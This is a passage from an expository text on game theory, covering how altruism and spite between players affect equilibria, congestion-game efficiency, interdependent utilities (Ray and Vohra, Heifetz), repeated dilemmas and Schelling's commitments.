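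The difference comes from how strongly the firms react to each other. Near both equilibria, a firm produces more when its rival does. Concern lowers a firm's best response to any given rival output, because each extra unit it produces reduces the price the rival gets. To use simpler numbers, suppose a firm's best response is half its rival's output plus 2, so both produce 4 in equilibrium. If concern lowers every best response by 0.5, the equilibrium falls to 3. Now suppose the best response is one and a half times the rival's output minus 2, which also gives an equilibrium of 4. Lowering it by 0.5 raises the equilibrium to 5, because each firm now wants to match the other only at that higher output.

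However, firms already at the high-output equilibrium would produce less if they became kinder. In the second case, a firm whose rival produces 4 would want to produce 3.5, the rival's best response to that would be 2.75, and output would keep falling, further from 5. The harm appears only in a comparison between a selfish pair already settled at 4 and a kinder pair already settled at 5, and any small disturbance would move either pair away from its equilibrium.

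### Stable and unstable equilibria

Milchtaich proved that this pattern holds for symmetric games in general. If the equilibrium strategy changes gradually as r rises, the players' common payoff rises when the strategy is stable throughout and falls when it is what he calls "definitely unstable" throughout.

To define stability, he imagines that everyone uses the same strategy and that the players switch one at a time to a nearby alternative. The original strategy is stable if, for every nearby alternative, the players lose on average by switching, and definitely unstable if they gain on average. An equilibrium requires only that the first player to switch does not gain, whereas stability also depends on the gains and losses of those who switch later. The definition is based only on incentives, not on assumptions about how players adjust over time.

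The two dilemmas used earlier show both cases. In the 4-3-2-0 dilemma, players with a weight r between 1/3 and 1 have a mixed equilibrium in which each cooperates with probability 2(1 − r)/(1 + r). This probability falls as r rises because players who care more about each other are indifferent between cooperating and defecting at a lower chance of cooperation from the other player. Their average payoff falls from 2.44 when r is 0.5 to 2.05 when r is 0.8. But this equilibrium is unstable, because if Bob became slightly more likely to cooperate, Ann would do best to cooperate every time. In the example dilemma, the mixed equilibrium is stable, since a player who expects more cooperation prefers to defect. There the average payoff rises from 2.10 when r is 0.4 to 2.56 when r is 0.5.

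Something similar happens when a large population contributes to a public good. If each extra contribution achieves less than the one before, more concern for others raises the equilibrium contribution. If each achieves more than the one before, an equilibrium in which people give part of what they have is unstable, and more concern lowers the amount given in that equilibrium. People who care more about others are willing to give even when a contribution achieves less, so they are indifferent about giving more at a lower total.

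The theorem does not cover equilibria that are neither stable nor definitely unstable, where the payoff can rise or fall as r increases. In one of Milchtaich's games with four actions, the payoff falls until r reaches 0.584 and then rises. The theorem also allows harm at some equilibria that players would actually reach. In Milchtaich's variant of rock-paper-scissors, a population settles at the mixed equilibrium if strategies spread when they earn more than average. This equilibrium is not stable in his sense, and the average payoff falls from 0.069 to 0.058 as r rises from 0 to 0.25.

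Games in which players have different roles are harder to analyse. Milchtaich had no fully suitable definition of stability for them, so he treated each player as equally likely to be in any role. This approach works for some games in which players choose a quantity, such as output. The printed theorem for this case has its directions reversed, but its proof gives the same result as for symmetric games. The approach does not help with ordinary two-player payoff tables, because only equilibria in which no player randomises can be stable in this sense, and these do not shift gradually as r changes.

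In the standard textbook market, however, Milchtaich showed that altruism between two identical firms never lowers their equilibrium profits, provided that each extra unit of total output adds less to total revenue than the one before, as it does when demand is a straight line. Mutual spite never raises their profits in such a market, although a firm may earn more than its rival if it alone is spiteful.

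### Routes and crowding

Computer scientists have studied the same question in congestion games. Each player chooses a route of one or more links, such as roads or network cables, and a link takes longer the more players use it. In a linear congestion game, the time on each link is a fixed amount plus a constant times the number of users. A selfish player minimises her own travel time, and an altruistic one minimises her own time plus r times the total time of everyone else.

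The usual measure is the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For a class of games, researchers look for the largest ratio any game in the class can produce. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues found that this ratio is (5 + 4r)/(2 + r) for linear congestion games, where r is 0 for selfish players and 1 for players who value everyone's time equally. The ratio rises from 2.5 to 3 as r goes from 0 to 1. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) built on this work. Bilò (2013), in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, describes players with r = 1 as half selfish and half altruistic. He found that the corresponding ratio for the best equilibrium is (1 + √3)/(r + √3), which falls from about 1.58 to 1 over the same range.

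| Game | Equilibrium | r = 0 | r = 1/2 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion game, any routes | Worst | 2.50 | 2.80 | 3.00 |
| Linear congestion game, any routes | Best | 1.58 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| One link per player, all links open to everyone | Worst without randomising | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Ten players sharing the cost of facilities | Worst | 10 | 20 | No limit |
| Ten players sharing the cost of facilities | Best (at most) | 2.93 | 1.96 | 1.00 |

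In an example from Chen and colleagues, altruism can trap drivers on long routes. Ann, Bob and Cara each have a slow street and a fast street. Travel time in minutes is twice the number of drivers on a slow street and equal to the number of drivers on a fast one. Each person can take a short route along their own two streets or a long route along both of the other drivers' slow streets and one of their fast streets. Ann's long route uses Bob's fast street, Bob's uses Cara's, and Cara's uses Ann's. If all three take their short routes, each needs 3 minutes. If all three take their long routes, every slow street carries two drivers and every fast street carries one, so each needs 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes.

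If Ann alone switches to her short route, her slow street carries three drivers and her fast street carries two, so her trip takes 8 minutes instead of 9. Bob's time does not change, because he loses 2 minutes on Ann's slow street and gains 2 on Cara's. Cara needs a minute more, because she shares Ann's fast street. A selfish Ann would switch, Bob and Cara would then do the same, and each trip would take 3 minutes. But if Ann values the others' time as much as her own, the minute she saves is worth no more to her than the minute Cara loses, so she has no reason to switch. The same is true of Bob and Cara, so all three trips still take 9 minutes.

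The short routes are also an equilibrium for these altruists. Players with r = 1 all want to minimise the total time, so none of them has a reason to change choices that achieve the minimum. This is why the best equilibrium becomes optimal. But these players can also get stuck at any set of choices where reducing the total would require several of them to change together.

The trap is worse when players split the cost of whatever they use. Suppose ten players with r = 1/2 share a facility that costs 20, so each pays 2. Another facility costs 1. If Ann switched to it alone, she would save 1, but the other nine would pay 2 more in total. She counts that as a loss of 1, which cancels her saving, so she stays. Selfish players would leave any shared facility that cost more than 10.

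Uneven concern can do even more damage. Bilò showed that when players may care fully about some people and not at all about others, the worst ratio in linear congestion games is 17/3, or about 5.67. Mutual friendships are enough to produce ratios this high. If concern isn't mutual, there may be no equilibrium unless players randomise. Caring about others more than oneself is also harmful. For r above 1, Caragiannis and colleagues' result for players with equal weights is 2 + r, which grows without limit as r increases.

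Altruism helps when each player uses only one link and every link is open to everyone, as with a row of checkout queues. If too many people have joined one queue, one person can reduce the total delay by moving, so an altruist will move. If players have different sets of links to choose from, the worst ratio rises with altruism, as it does for longer routes. Chen and colleagues also showed that the benefit disappears if players randomise. When n players choose at random among n identical links, the average total delay is 2n − 1, compared with a minimum of n, and this remains an equilibrium however altruistic they are.

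### Mixing altruists with selfish drivers

In very large populations, where one driver's effect on traffic is tiny, the harm has a different source. If every driver is fully altruistic, the equilibrium is optimal. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studied populations in which some drivers are fully altruistic and the rest are selfish.

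The problem can arise with just three parallel roads. Half the drivers are altruists and half are selfish. Both groups can use a shortcut, which takes 20 minutes multiplied by the share of all drivers who use it. The altruists' only alternative is a long road that always takes 19 minutes, and the selfish drivers' only alternative is a side road that always takes 10.5. If everyone behaved selfishly, the shortcut would fill until it also took 10.5 minutes, and every driver's trip would take that long.

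An altruist also counts the delay she causes other drivers. When half of all drivers use the shortcut, it takes 10 minutes, and each driver on it adds a total of 10 minutes to the others' trips. The altruist therefore counts the shortcut as 20 minutes and takes the long road, and selfish drivers take her place on the shortcut. Each altruist's trip becomes 8.5 minutes longer, each selfish driver's trip becomes half a minute shorter, and the average time rises from 10.5 to 14.5 minutes.

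If the long road took almost 20 minutes and the side road just over 10, the average would be almost 1.5 times what it would be if everyone were selfish. Brown proved that this ratio is the upper limit when delays rise linearly with traffic and the network is built by joining roads end to end or side by side. In such networks, the total travel time of selfish drivers is never more than 4/3 of the optimum. The potential increase from mixing altruists and selfish drivers is largest when the population is evenly split, and is at most 10% when one driver in ten is an altruist. It is larger when delays rise more steeply with traffic. If they rise with the fourth power of traffic, an even split can triple the total time.

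According to earlier work that Brown cites, adding altruists to parallel roads never makes the total worse than with selfish drivers alone, as long as everyone may use every road. With access to every road in the example, the altruists would take the side road instead of the long one. But on some more complicated networks, altruists can do harm even if everyone may use every route.

These findings are consistent because they are about different effects. With a few players, concern for others can support a bad equilibrium as well as a good one, so the worst ratio rises while the best one falls. With many small drivers, the harm comes from selfish drivers who take the space that altruists give up, and it disappears when everyone is altruistic. The drivers' trap doesn't contradict Milchtaich's theorem, because the theorem applies to a single equilibrium as it shifts gradually, while in the trap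 concern creates an equilibrium that selfish players would not have had.

### Are the worst cases typical?

A worst-case ratio gives a limit for every network in a class, but it doesn't measure how often networks come close to it. Different networks reach the limit at different values of r, so the rise from 2.5 to 3 does not mean that a given network gets 20% worse when its users become kinder. In Chen and colleagues' family of examples, a slow street takes 1 + r minutes per driver, so each degree of altruism has a different network.

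The traps can also occur without exact ties. If the slow streets took 1.9 minutes per driver instead of 2, Ann would save 0.9 minutes by switching and Cara would still lose 1, so an altruist with r = 1 would strictly prefer to stay. Each driver would then take 8.6 minutes instead of 2.9. Unlike the two firms at their high-output equilibrium, these drivers would return to their long routes after a small disturbance.

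Chen and colleagues acknowledged that critics had questioned the predictive power of such bounds because players may not be selfish and may be unable to find an equilibrium, which can be a hard computational problem. Their work allows for altruism and replaces equilibrium with the weaker assumption that, over many rounds, no player could have done noticeably better by always choosing the same route. For altruists, "better" includes their concern for others. The limit of (5 + 4r)/(2 + r) still applies to the average total cost.

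This makes the limit a more reliable guarantee, but it still does not predict what usually happens. The equilibrium players reach depends on where they start and whether anyone coordinates them. If a planner suggested the best possible routes, drivers with r = 1 would follow them, but selfish drivers might not.

### When only one side cares

If Ann cares about Bob but he is selfish, he may exploit her. In the example dilemma, a moderately altruistic Ann cooperates while Bob defects. She gets 0 instead of the 1 she would get if both defected, but their total payoff rises from 2 to 5. She is worse off materially but not by her own standards, since she prefers this outcome to mutual defection.

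A lone altruist can do better if the other player responds to her restraint. *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (Azad and Musacchio, 2011) describes two network users who each have a link to the same destination. Each link becomes congested very suddenly when nearly full. To avoid this, a selfish user diverts some traffic through an expensive connection to the other's link, and the other responds by diverting even more. In equilibrium, each sends nearly half of its traffic this way, although both would be better off using only their own links. A user who takes the other's delays into account can reduce both users' costs, and her own gain can be arbitrarily large. But the other user must believe that she will remain altruistic and adjust to it.

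Concern can also backfire when the other person expects to benefit from it. Suppose Bob first decides whether to work, and Ann then decides whether to help him. The table lists Ann's material payoff first.

| | Ann helps | Ann does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob works** | 8, 6 | 10, 4 |
| **Bob idles** | 8, 5 | 10, 0 |

If Ann is selfish, she never helps, so Bob works and their payoffs total 14. If she instead puts a weight of 0.45 on Bob's payoff, she still does not help when he works, because 10 + 0.45 × 4 is more than 8 + 0.45 × 6. But she helps when he idles, because 8 + 0.45 × 5 is more than 10. Bob knows this and idles, which gives him 5 instead of 4 and reduces the total to 13. He would idle even if he put the same weight on Ann's payoff.

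In 1988, Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull analysed a version of what economists call the Samaritan's dilemma, in which people save too little because they expect others to support them. Milchtaich cites their paper as early evidence that altruism can lead to inefficient results even when two people in different roles care equally about each other.

In the example, Bob would get 6 if he worked and Ann still helped him, and she would be no worse off than she is when he idles. She could promise to help only if he works, but he would not believe her, because once he has idled she would rather help than see him go without. The problem arises when both have weights between 0.4 and 0.5, because below 0.4 Ann would not help an idle Bob, and above 0.5 Bob would care enough about Ann's loss to work.

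## What changes when players care about each other's happiness, not only each other's payoffs?

Edgeworth's formula puts a weight on what Bob gets, such as money or a harvest. Someone fond of Bob may care instead about how happy he is, and if he is fond of her too, his happiness depends partly on hers. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, give the example of two friends at dinner. Each is glad of whatever makes the other happy, including the meal and their concern for each other. Since each friend's happiness depends on the other's, it is not obvious that either has a definite value.

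In 2009, David Bell and Ralph Keeney proposed a way to avoid the circularity that arises when each person's happiness depends on the other's. They counted only what each person gets from her own outcome, because anything more would count the same pleasure twice. Simon and colleagues keep the circularity and try to solve it. They argue that an accurate account of a person's well-being includes the part that comes from caring about others.

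### Solving for both utilities at once

Let x be Ann's own enjoyment, meaning what her utility would be if she did not care about Bob, and let y be Bob's. Each of them adds a times the other's utility:

Ann's utility = x + a × Bob's utility

Bob's utility = y + a × Ann's utility

Putting the second equation into the first gives

Ann's utility = (x + a × y) / (1 − a²),

and Bob's is the same with x and y exchanged. With a = 1/2, Ann's utility is 4/3 of her own enjoyment plus 2/3 of Bob's. If the two gardeners both work and harvest 3, each has a utility of 6. They can also reach this number step by step. Each starts with 3 and adds half of the other's 3, which makes 4.5. Each then adds half of the other's 4.5 to the original 3, which makes 5.25, and further rounds bring them closer and closer to 6.

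In this solution, Bob's enjoyment counts half as much as Ann's own, so she makes the same choices as if she put a weight r of 1/2 directly on it. For two people with utilities of this form, the feedback between their happiness multiplies both terms by the same number, so this double counting scales up their utilities without changing their choices. We therefore cannot tell from a person's choices between the two people's payoffs whether that person cares about the other's payoff or the other's happiness.

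With three people, it can matter whether players care about each other's happiness or only each other's payoffs. In an example from *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023), Bob cares about Ann, while Ann and Cara care about each other. Solving the three equations for their utilities shows that Cara's enjoyment affects Bob's utility, although he may not know that she exists.

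### When feelings are too strong

With a = 2, the same formula makes Ann's utility −(x + 2y)/3. If both gardeners work, each has a utility of −3, and if both rest, each has −1. So two people who like their harvests and love each other would supposedly be happier with smaller harvests.

The economist David Pearce, who studied such systems in his 1983 doctoral thesis, objected that no plausible process leads to this solution. If Ann's enjoyment falls by 1, her utility should at first fall by 1. Bob's then falls by 2, which lowers hers by another 4, and the losses keep growing. *Games with Synergistic Preferences* (Jamison 2011) therefore defines utilities as the limit of repeated reassessment. Two people with a = 2 and an enjoyment of 1 each would go from 1 to 3, 7 and 15 as each grew happier thinking about the other. Because these numbers grow without limit, the two have no utilities under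 this definition, even though −1 each satisfies the equations.

With a = 1, the equations usually have no solution. Ann's utility is x plus Bob's, and Bob's is y plus Ann's. Both equations can hold only if the enjoyments x and y sum to zero, in which case there are infinitely many solutions.

A system can also have several separate solutions. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, use an example from Jorge Vásquez and Marek Weretka in which each person's utility is the square root of the other's. The equations hold if both utilities are 0 or if both are 1, so the same actions could leave the two people either both unhappy or both happy.

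### The condition for a well-behaved system

Pearce, Hajime Hori and Sadao Kanaya, and Bergstrom in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (1999) looked for conditions under which interdependent utilities have one sensible solution. When a change in one person's happiness affects other people's happiness and feeds back, each round of effects must be weaker than the last, so that the effects die out.

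For any number of people, let J be a table of weights in which row i, column j holds the weight that person i puts on person j's utility, with zeros on the diagonal. If e is the list of enjoyments and u the list of utilities, then u = e + Ju. The solution is u = (I − J)⁻¹e, where I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Bergstrom showed that one can study well-behaved systems through matrices with a dominant diagonal. I − J has this property if there are positive numbers h, one for each person, such that for every person i

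hᵢ > the sum over all others j of hⱼ × |Jᵢⱼ|.

The numbers h set the units for each person's utility. In the right units, the weights in each row, ignoring their signs, must add up to less than 1. When feelings are not linear, J contains the effect of a small change in each person's utility, and the condition must hold wherever those effects vary.

For two people who put weights a and b on each other's utility, the condition is that a × b lies between −1 and 1. One person can therefore care a lot about the other if the other's weight is small enough. In a group whose members all put the same positive weight on one another, that weight must be below 1 divided by the number of others. The limit is 1 for two people, 1/2 for three and 1/9 for ten, so a weight of 0.6 is acceptable only in a pair.

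### Ray and Vohra's theorem

Ray and Vohra studied games in which a player's utility depends on her own action and on the other players' utilities. What others do affects her only through how well off it makes them. They call such a game coherent if it meets two requirements for every combination of actions:

- Exactly one set of utilities satisfies all the equations.
- If people start from a set of utilities whose largest number, ignoring signs, is above some limit, reassessing them makes that largest number smaller.

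The same must hold for the remaining players when one fixes the utilities of any others, a condition called subcoherence. Finally, each player's utility must be continuous in the others' utilities, so it cannot jump when theirs change slightly. Under these conditions, every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal. This is true whether the players love each other, hate each other or have mixed feelings, and even if a player's love turns to hate as the other becomes better off.

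The theorem applies to the gardeners when their feelings for each other are moderate. The table gives Ann's and Bob's utilities for three values of a, the weight each puts on the other's utility.

| Ann's choice, Bob's choice | Fond, a = 1/2 | Spiteful, a = −1/2 | Very spiteful, a = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, work | 6, 6 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Work, rest | 4.67, 3.33 | 3.33, −0.67 | −0.33, 1.67 |
| Rest, work | 3.33, 4.67 | −0.67, 3.33 | 1.67, −0.33 |
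| Rest, rest | 2, 2 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.33 |

In the first two cases, both gardeners work and the result is Pareto optimal. Two fond gardeners agree that this is the best outcome, and Ray and Vohra prove that whenever no player resents another, one set of utilities is best for every player. Spiteful gardeners disagree about which outcome is best. Bob would be happiest if he worked and Ann rested, which is also Pareto optimal, but Ann will not choose to rest.

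The third case is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the solution for a = −2, each gardener's utility falls when their own harvest rises, so both rest, although both would be better off if both worked. Ray and Vohra use an equivalent example, credited to Bergstrom, in which Hatfield and McCoy hate each other so much that neither drinks his whiskey. The theorem does not apply because the second requirement fails. Reassessing makes large utilities even larger, as it did with a = 2.

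The players in such a game don't need to have feelings. Ray and Vohra also apply the theorem to a model of industrialisation by Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. Each firm decides whether to replace cottage production with a factory, which has a fixed cost. Profits add to national income, and consumers spend that income on every firm's goods, so one firm's profit raises demand for all the others. The model has a single equilibrium, which is efficient. A factory helps other firms only if it makes a profit, and a firm that expects a profit already has a reason to build one, so the economy doesn't get stuck without factories because each firm is waiting for the others.

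### The proof for two players

The proof shows that when Ann and Bob are at an equilibrium, no other pair of actions would make one of them better off without making the other worse off.

The first step is to show that Ann could not gain by switching to her action from the better pair if Bob's utility stayed the same. In reality, his utility would change and affect hers. To account for this, we fix Ann's new action and Bob's old one, and start from a guess at Ann's utility. The guess determines Bob's utility, which together with her new action gives a revised value for hers. Her true utility after the switch is the only value that this revision leaves unchanged. Revision also lowers very high guesses and raises very low ones. Because the revised value changes continuously with the guess, revision must raise every guess below her true utility and lower every guess above it.

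If the guess is Ann's equilibrium utility, Bob's utility is also at its equilibrium level, because he has not changed his action. The revised figure is then what Ann would get from switching if his utility stayed the same. If that figure were higher than her equilibrium utility, her true utility after switching would be higher too, so she would not have been at an equilibrium. In the linear case, this holds because the echoes multiply her gain by 1/(1 − ab), which is positive.

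The second step compares the two pairs of actions. Suppose first that Ann resents Bob. In the supposedly better pair, Bob is at least as well off as before, which cannot help Ann. Her new action would not have made her better off if his utility had stayed the same, so she is not better off now. If Bob is fond of Ann, he gains nothing from her utility because she is no better off, and his new action does not help him either. If he resents her, the same argument applies to him as to Ann. In both cases, neither is better off.

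If both people are fond of each other, the argument starts from their equilibrium utilities and reassesses them under the supposedly better pair of actions. By the first step, the first reassessment raises neither person's utility. A fall in one person's utility lowers the other's, so further reassessments can't raise either, and the utilities settle at a solution no higher than the equilibrium. These actions would then have two solutions, this one and the assumed one that is better than the equilibrium, but coherence allows only one.

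Ray and Vohra use a diagram to handle feelings that change sign. For the better pair of actions, they draw one curve for Ann's utility given Bob's and another for Bob's given Ann's. The curves meet at the better utilities, and the first step, continuity and the limit on extreme utilities together imply that they also meet elsewhere. With three or more players there may be no second meeting point, so the proof removes one or more players at a time while keeping their utilities fixed, which requires subcoherence. Ray and Vohra give a three-player example that is coherent but not subcoherent, in which an equilibrium is worse for everyone than another outcome.

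### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma does not fit

One can rewrite the example dilemma so that Ann's payoff seems to depend on Bob's payoff instead of his action. If she cooperates, she gets 3 when he has 3 and 0 when he has 5. If she defects, she gets 5 when he has 0 and 1 when he has 1. Ray and Vohra prove that a continuous rewriting of this kind exists for a very wide class of games, but it cannot also be coherent if the game has an equilibrium that is not Pareto optimal.

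To see why in the dilemma, suppose the rewritten game is coherent. Mutual defection is an equilibrium with a utility of 1 each, so by the first step of the proof, cooperating would give Ann at most 1 if Bob's utility stayed at 1. When Bob's utility is very low, cooperating must give her more utility than he has. So at some value of Bob's utility no higher than 1, cooperating gives her exactly as much as he has. Because the game is symmetric, both players' equations hold at that value when both cooperate. They also hold when each has a utility of 3, so mutual cooperation has two sets of utilities, which contradicts coherence.

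Dropping continuity allows a coherent but strange version. For a dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, Ray and Vohra construct a player whose utility from cooperating falls to 0 as the other's utility rises to 4.5, then jumps to 4.5 once the other's utility exceeds 4.5. They conclude that continuity, which often looks like a technicality, is a substantive assumption here.

Ordinary altruism in a dilemma does not meet the theorem's conditions either. Suppose each player's utility is their own payoff plus a tenth of the other's utility. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium and gives each a utility of 1.11, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.33. These preferences are coherent, but Bob's defection reduces Ann's payoff directly, regardless of how it affects his own happiness. The theorem also does not cover the drivers stuck on long routes, because other drivers delay them directly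 by being on the road.

Jamison applied interdependent utilities to games of this ordinary kind. In one of his dilemmas, a player gives equal weight to her own payoff and the other player's utility. Against a defector, cooperating raises her utility by 3 if the other player is selfish, but by only 1 if the other is an altruist like her. Jamison's explanation is that an altruist hurt by her defection takes some comfort in her gain. But the result depends on how he scales utility. His altruists count their own payoffs at half value, while selfish players count theirs in full. If everyone's own payoff counts in full, as in the equations above, the player gives the other's payoff the same weight relative to her own in both cases.

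### Gifts, cakes and spaghetti

The theorem seemed to conflict with two earlier results. Kenneth Arrow had concluded in 1981 that gift-giving among more than two people who care about each other is generally inefficient. Suppose Ann and Bob each count a unit of Cara's utility as half a unit of their own, and a gift that costs the giver 1 adds 1.5 to Cara's enjoyment. Ann would lose 1 and gain 0.75 by giving, so she does not give, and neither does Bob. If both gave, Cara's enjoyment would rise by 3 and each giver would lose 1 and gain 1.5, so all three would be better off.

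Pearce had found a similar problem between generations that share a cake. Each generation eats some and leaves the rest. The amounts they choose are not Pareto optimal, even though all the generations care about each other's utility.

Heifetz and colleagues attribute both results to the fact that people's actions still affect each other directly. Cara's enjoyment depends on whether Ann gives, and a generation cannot eat cake that earlier generations have already eaten. One could let later generations choose any amount and assign them a very low utility if they tried to eat more than was left, but their utility would then depend on what earlier generations had eaten.

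Heifetz (2023), in *The non-dismal science of intergenerational affective interactions*, proves that generations choose efficiently if earlier choices do not restrict later ones and each generation cares about the others' well-being but not about what they choose. Different tastes alone therefore do not explain inefficiency between generations. The result does not cover problems like sharing a cake across generations, where what one generation consumes is gone for the next.

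The same difficulty returns in markets because goods are limited. Heifetz and colleagues adapt an example of Bergstrom's in which Romeo and Juliet each own one unit of spaghetti and some money. Each one's enjoyment of spaghetti is the square root of the amount eaten. Romeo puts a weight of 2 on Juliet's utility, and she puts 1/4 on his. In the market equilibrium, each eats one unit, and leaving money aside, Romeo's utility is 6 and Juliet's is 2.5. If he ate 0.29 units and she ate 1.71, their utilities would rise to about 6.3 and 2.9. Romeo would gladly give Juliet some of his spaghetti, but people in this market can only buy for themselves.

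### A weaker condition

The theorem assumes that a player who considers changing her action can work out the effect on everyone's utility, including people she knows nothing about. Heifetz and colleagues assume less. In their "affective equilibrium", each person chooses the best action given how well off the others seem to be, and those impressions turn out to be correct. They prove that every such equilibrium is Pareto optimal if feelings vary smoothly and I − J is a P-matrix, which means that its determinant is positive, as is that of every smaller matrix made by deleting the same people's rows and columns. Equivalently, whenever people misjudge each other's utilities, at least one person's resulting utility is lower than an overestimate of it or higher than an underestimate of it.

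For two people, the condition is that ab is less than 1. Heifetz and colleagues point out that Ray and Vohra's limit on extreme utilities requires both weights to be between −1 and 1, which excludes Romeo's weight of 2. But measuring his utility in units three times as large changes his weight on Juliet's utility to 2/3 and hers on his to 3/4. Changing units affects neither the equilibria nor whether they are Pareto optimal, so Ray and Vohra's theorem still covers a game with these feelings, provided the players affect each other only through their utilities.

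The really new cases are those in which ab, the product of the two weights, is −1 or below, so that one person strongly loves someone who strongly hates her. Suppose Ann's weight on Bob's utility is 2 and his on hers is −2. Her utility is then (x + 2y)/5 and his is (y − 2x)/5. But if Bob overestimates her utility by 1, his own falls by 2, which lowers hers by 4, which in turn raises his by 8. Heifetz and colleagues acknowledge that reassessment moves away from the solution in such cases. Pearce's objection to implausible solutions therefore applies here too, even though each person still gains from their own enjoyment.

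### How many situations meet the conditions?

Ray and Vohra say they are not trying to show that such games are widespread. Their examples include people whose ambitions depend on how happy those around them are, and firms that provoke regulation by making large profits. In both examples, they must assume that others' actions matter only through the resulting utilities or profits. The theorem no longer applies if the public objects to how a firm earns its money and not just to how much it earns.

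Many kinds of concern for others fail the same test. A mother who wants her son to eat vegetables, whether or not they make him happy, cares about his action rather than his happiness. Similarly, someone may envy a neighbour's car rather than the neighbour's happiness. Reciprocity in Rabin's model also fails the test, because it depends on what a player could have done and what he intended.

Coherence is a separate restriction. Ray and Vohra note that a small change in people's feelings usually preserves both coherence and incoherence, so neither is a rare accident. They consider coherence a reasonable assumption, though not always, when people really affect each other only through their utilities, and a much stronger one for an ordinary game rewritten in that form.

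Heifetz and colleagues are interested in the theorem partly for philosophical reasons. A common objection to leaving everyone free to choose their own actions is that it can leave everyone worse off when people affect one another. The theorem identifies a small class of games where this cannot happen. They cite a 1986 result by Pradeep Dubey that Nash equilibria are typically not Pareto optimal, and conclude that games of love and hate are exceptional.

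## Is concern for others necessary for cooperation, and is it enough?

Two players who care nothing for each other can still cooperate if they expect to meet again. Suppose Ann and Bob are selfish and play the example dilemma repeatedly. After each round, they play another with probability d, so neither knows which round will be the last. Each cooperates as long as both have always cooperated. If either defects, both defect in every later round.

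If they keep cooperating, Ann can expect a total of

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

If she defects now, she gets 5 once. Bob then defects for good, so she can do no better than defect as well and get 1 in each later round:

5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − d shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, or

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

A game with d = 1/2 lasts only two rounds on average, so selfish players do not need a long future together.

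The threat to answer defection with defection is believable because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round. But the threat fails if both players know which round is the last. Both would defect in that round whatever had happened before, so neither could use it to punish a defection in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both defect from the start.

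Under permanent punishment, cooperation also ends for good if Bob once mistakes a cooperative move for a defection. Tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move, is more forgiving but deters defection less. Someone who defects once against it and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so d must be at least 2/3 to make this unprofitable.

Concern for others can make a threat of punishment less credible. If Ann and Bob each put a weight of 1/2 on the other's payoff, each would rather cooperate than defect even when the other defects, so neither would believe a threat of permanent mutual defection. They would need a different punishment, such as one in which the offender cooperates from then on while the other defects.

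### The folk theorem

The folk theorem generalises this result. If the game is likely enough to continue, every set of average payoffs that the players could reach by some pattern of play results from some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could hold her to. In the example dilemma, that lowest payoff is 1, because a player can always get at least 1 by defecting.

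The theorem's weakness is that it allows so many equilibria of the repeated game, including permanent defection and many unfair arrangements. Suppose Bob defects in every other round while Ann always cooperates, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual defection. Ann averages 1.5 per round and Bob averages 4. If the chance of another round is at least 85%, Ann does best to keep cooperating, because she would get only 1 per round after defecting.

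*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes an equilibrium of a repeated game as a norm, made up of a way to behave, a rule for recognising a breach and a response that makes breaches unprofitable. Selfish players can keep to a good norm once they have one, but the folk theorem gives no reason to expect a good norm rather than a bad one.

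### Commitments, threats and promises

Players who meet only once cannot punish each other later, but they may be able to bind themselves beforehand. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a player can gain by giving up some of her own choices. In the meeting game, if Ann can bind herself to go to the café and Bob knows it, he will go there too, because a payoff of 1 is better than nothing.

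In Schelling's main example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay only $16,000. He bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than that. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller knows about it before making his own commitment and the buyer cannot get out of it. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, so the buyer should choose someone hard to reach. If buyer and seller commit themselves to different prices in letters that cross in the post, there is no sale.

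A threat is a commitment to respond to another's action in a way one would otherwise avoid. Schelling distinguished it from a warning, which is only a statement of what one would do anyway. Saying "I will call the police" to a trespasser is a warning, while saying "I will shoot" is a threat. By this definition, permanent defection in the repeated dilemma is closer to a warning.

Once a threat has failed to deter, carrying it out only does more harm, so the threatener has to change her incentives in advance. She might stake her reputation on carrying it out, or hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on doing so. Schelling advised leaving as little room for judgement as possible, because the other side will expect her to use any loophole. Dividing a threat into small steps also helps. Few recipients of foreign aid would believe a threat to end it completely, but a donor who makes a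 small cut after each misuse of funds soon shows that more cuts will follow. A person known to be vengeful may need none of these devices.

Promises matter when an agreement leaves someone with a reason to cheat. Suppose Ann moves first in the example dilemma and Bob sees her choice. She expects him to defect whatever she does, so she defects too and both get 1. If Bob can make a binding promise to cooperate if she does, she cooperates and both get 3. His promise alone is enough because he moves second, but if they moved at the same time, both would have to promise.

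The person who receives a promise must be able to enforce it. Schelling therefore counted the "right" to be sued among a company's advantages, because nobody would lend the company money without it. A kidnapper who would like to release his victim may find no way to let the victim make a believable promise of silence. The person who receives a promise must also be able to see whether it has been kept, so employers often pay salespeople for sales instead of effort.

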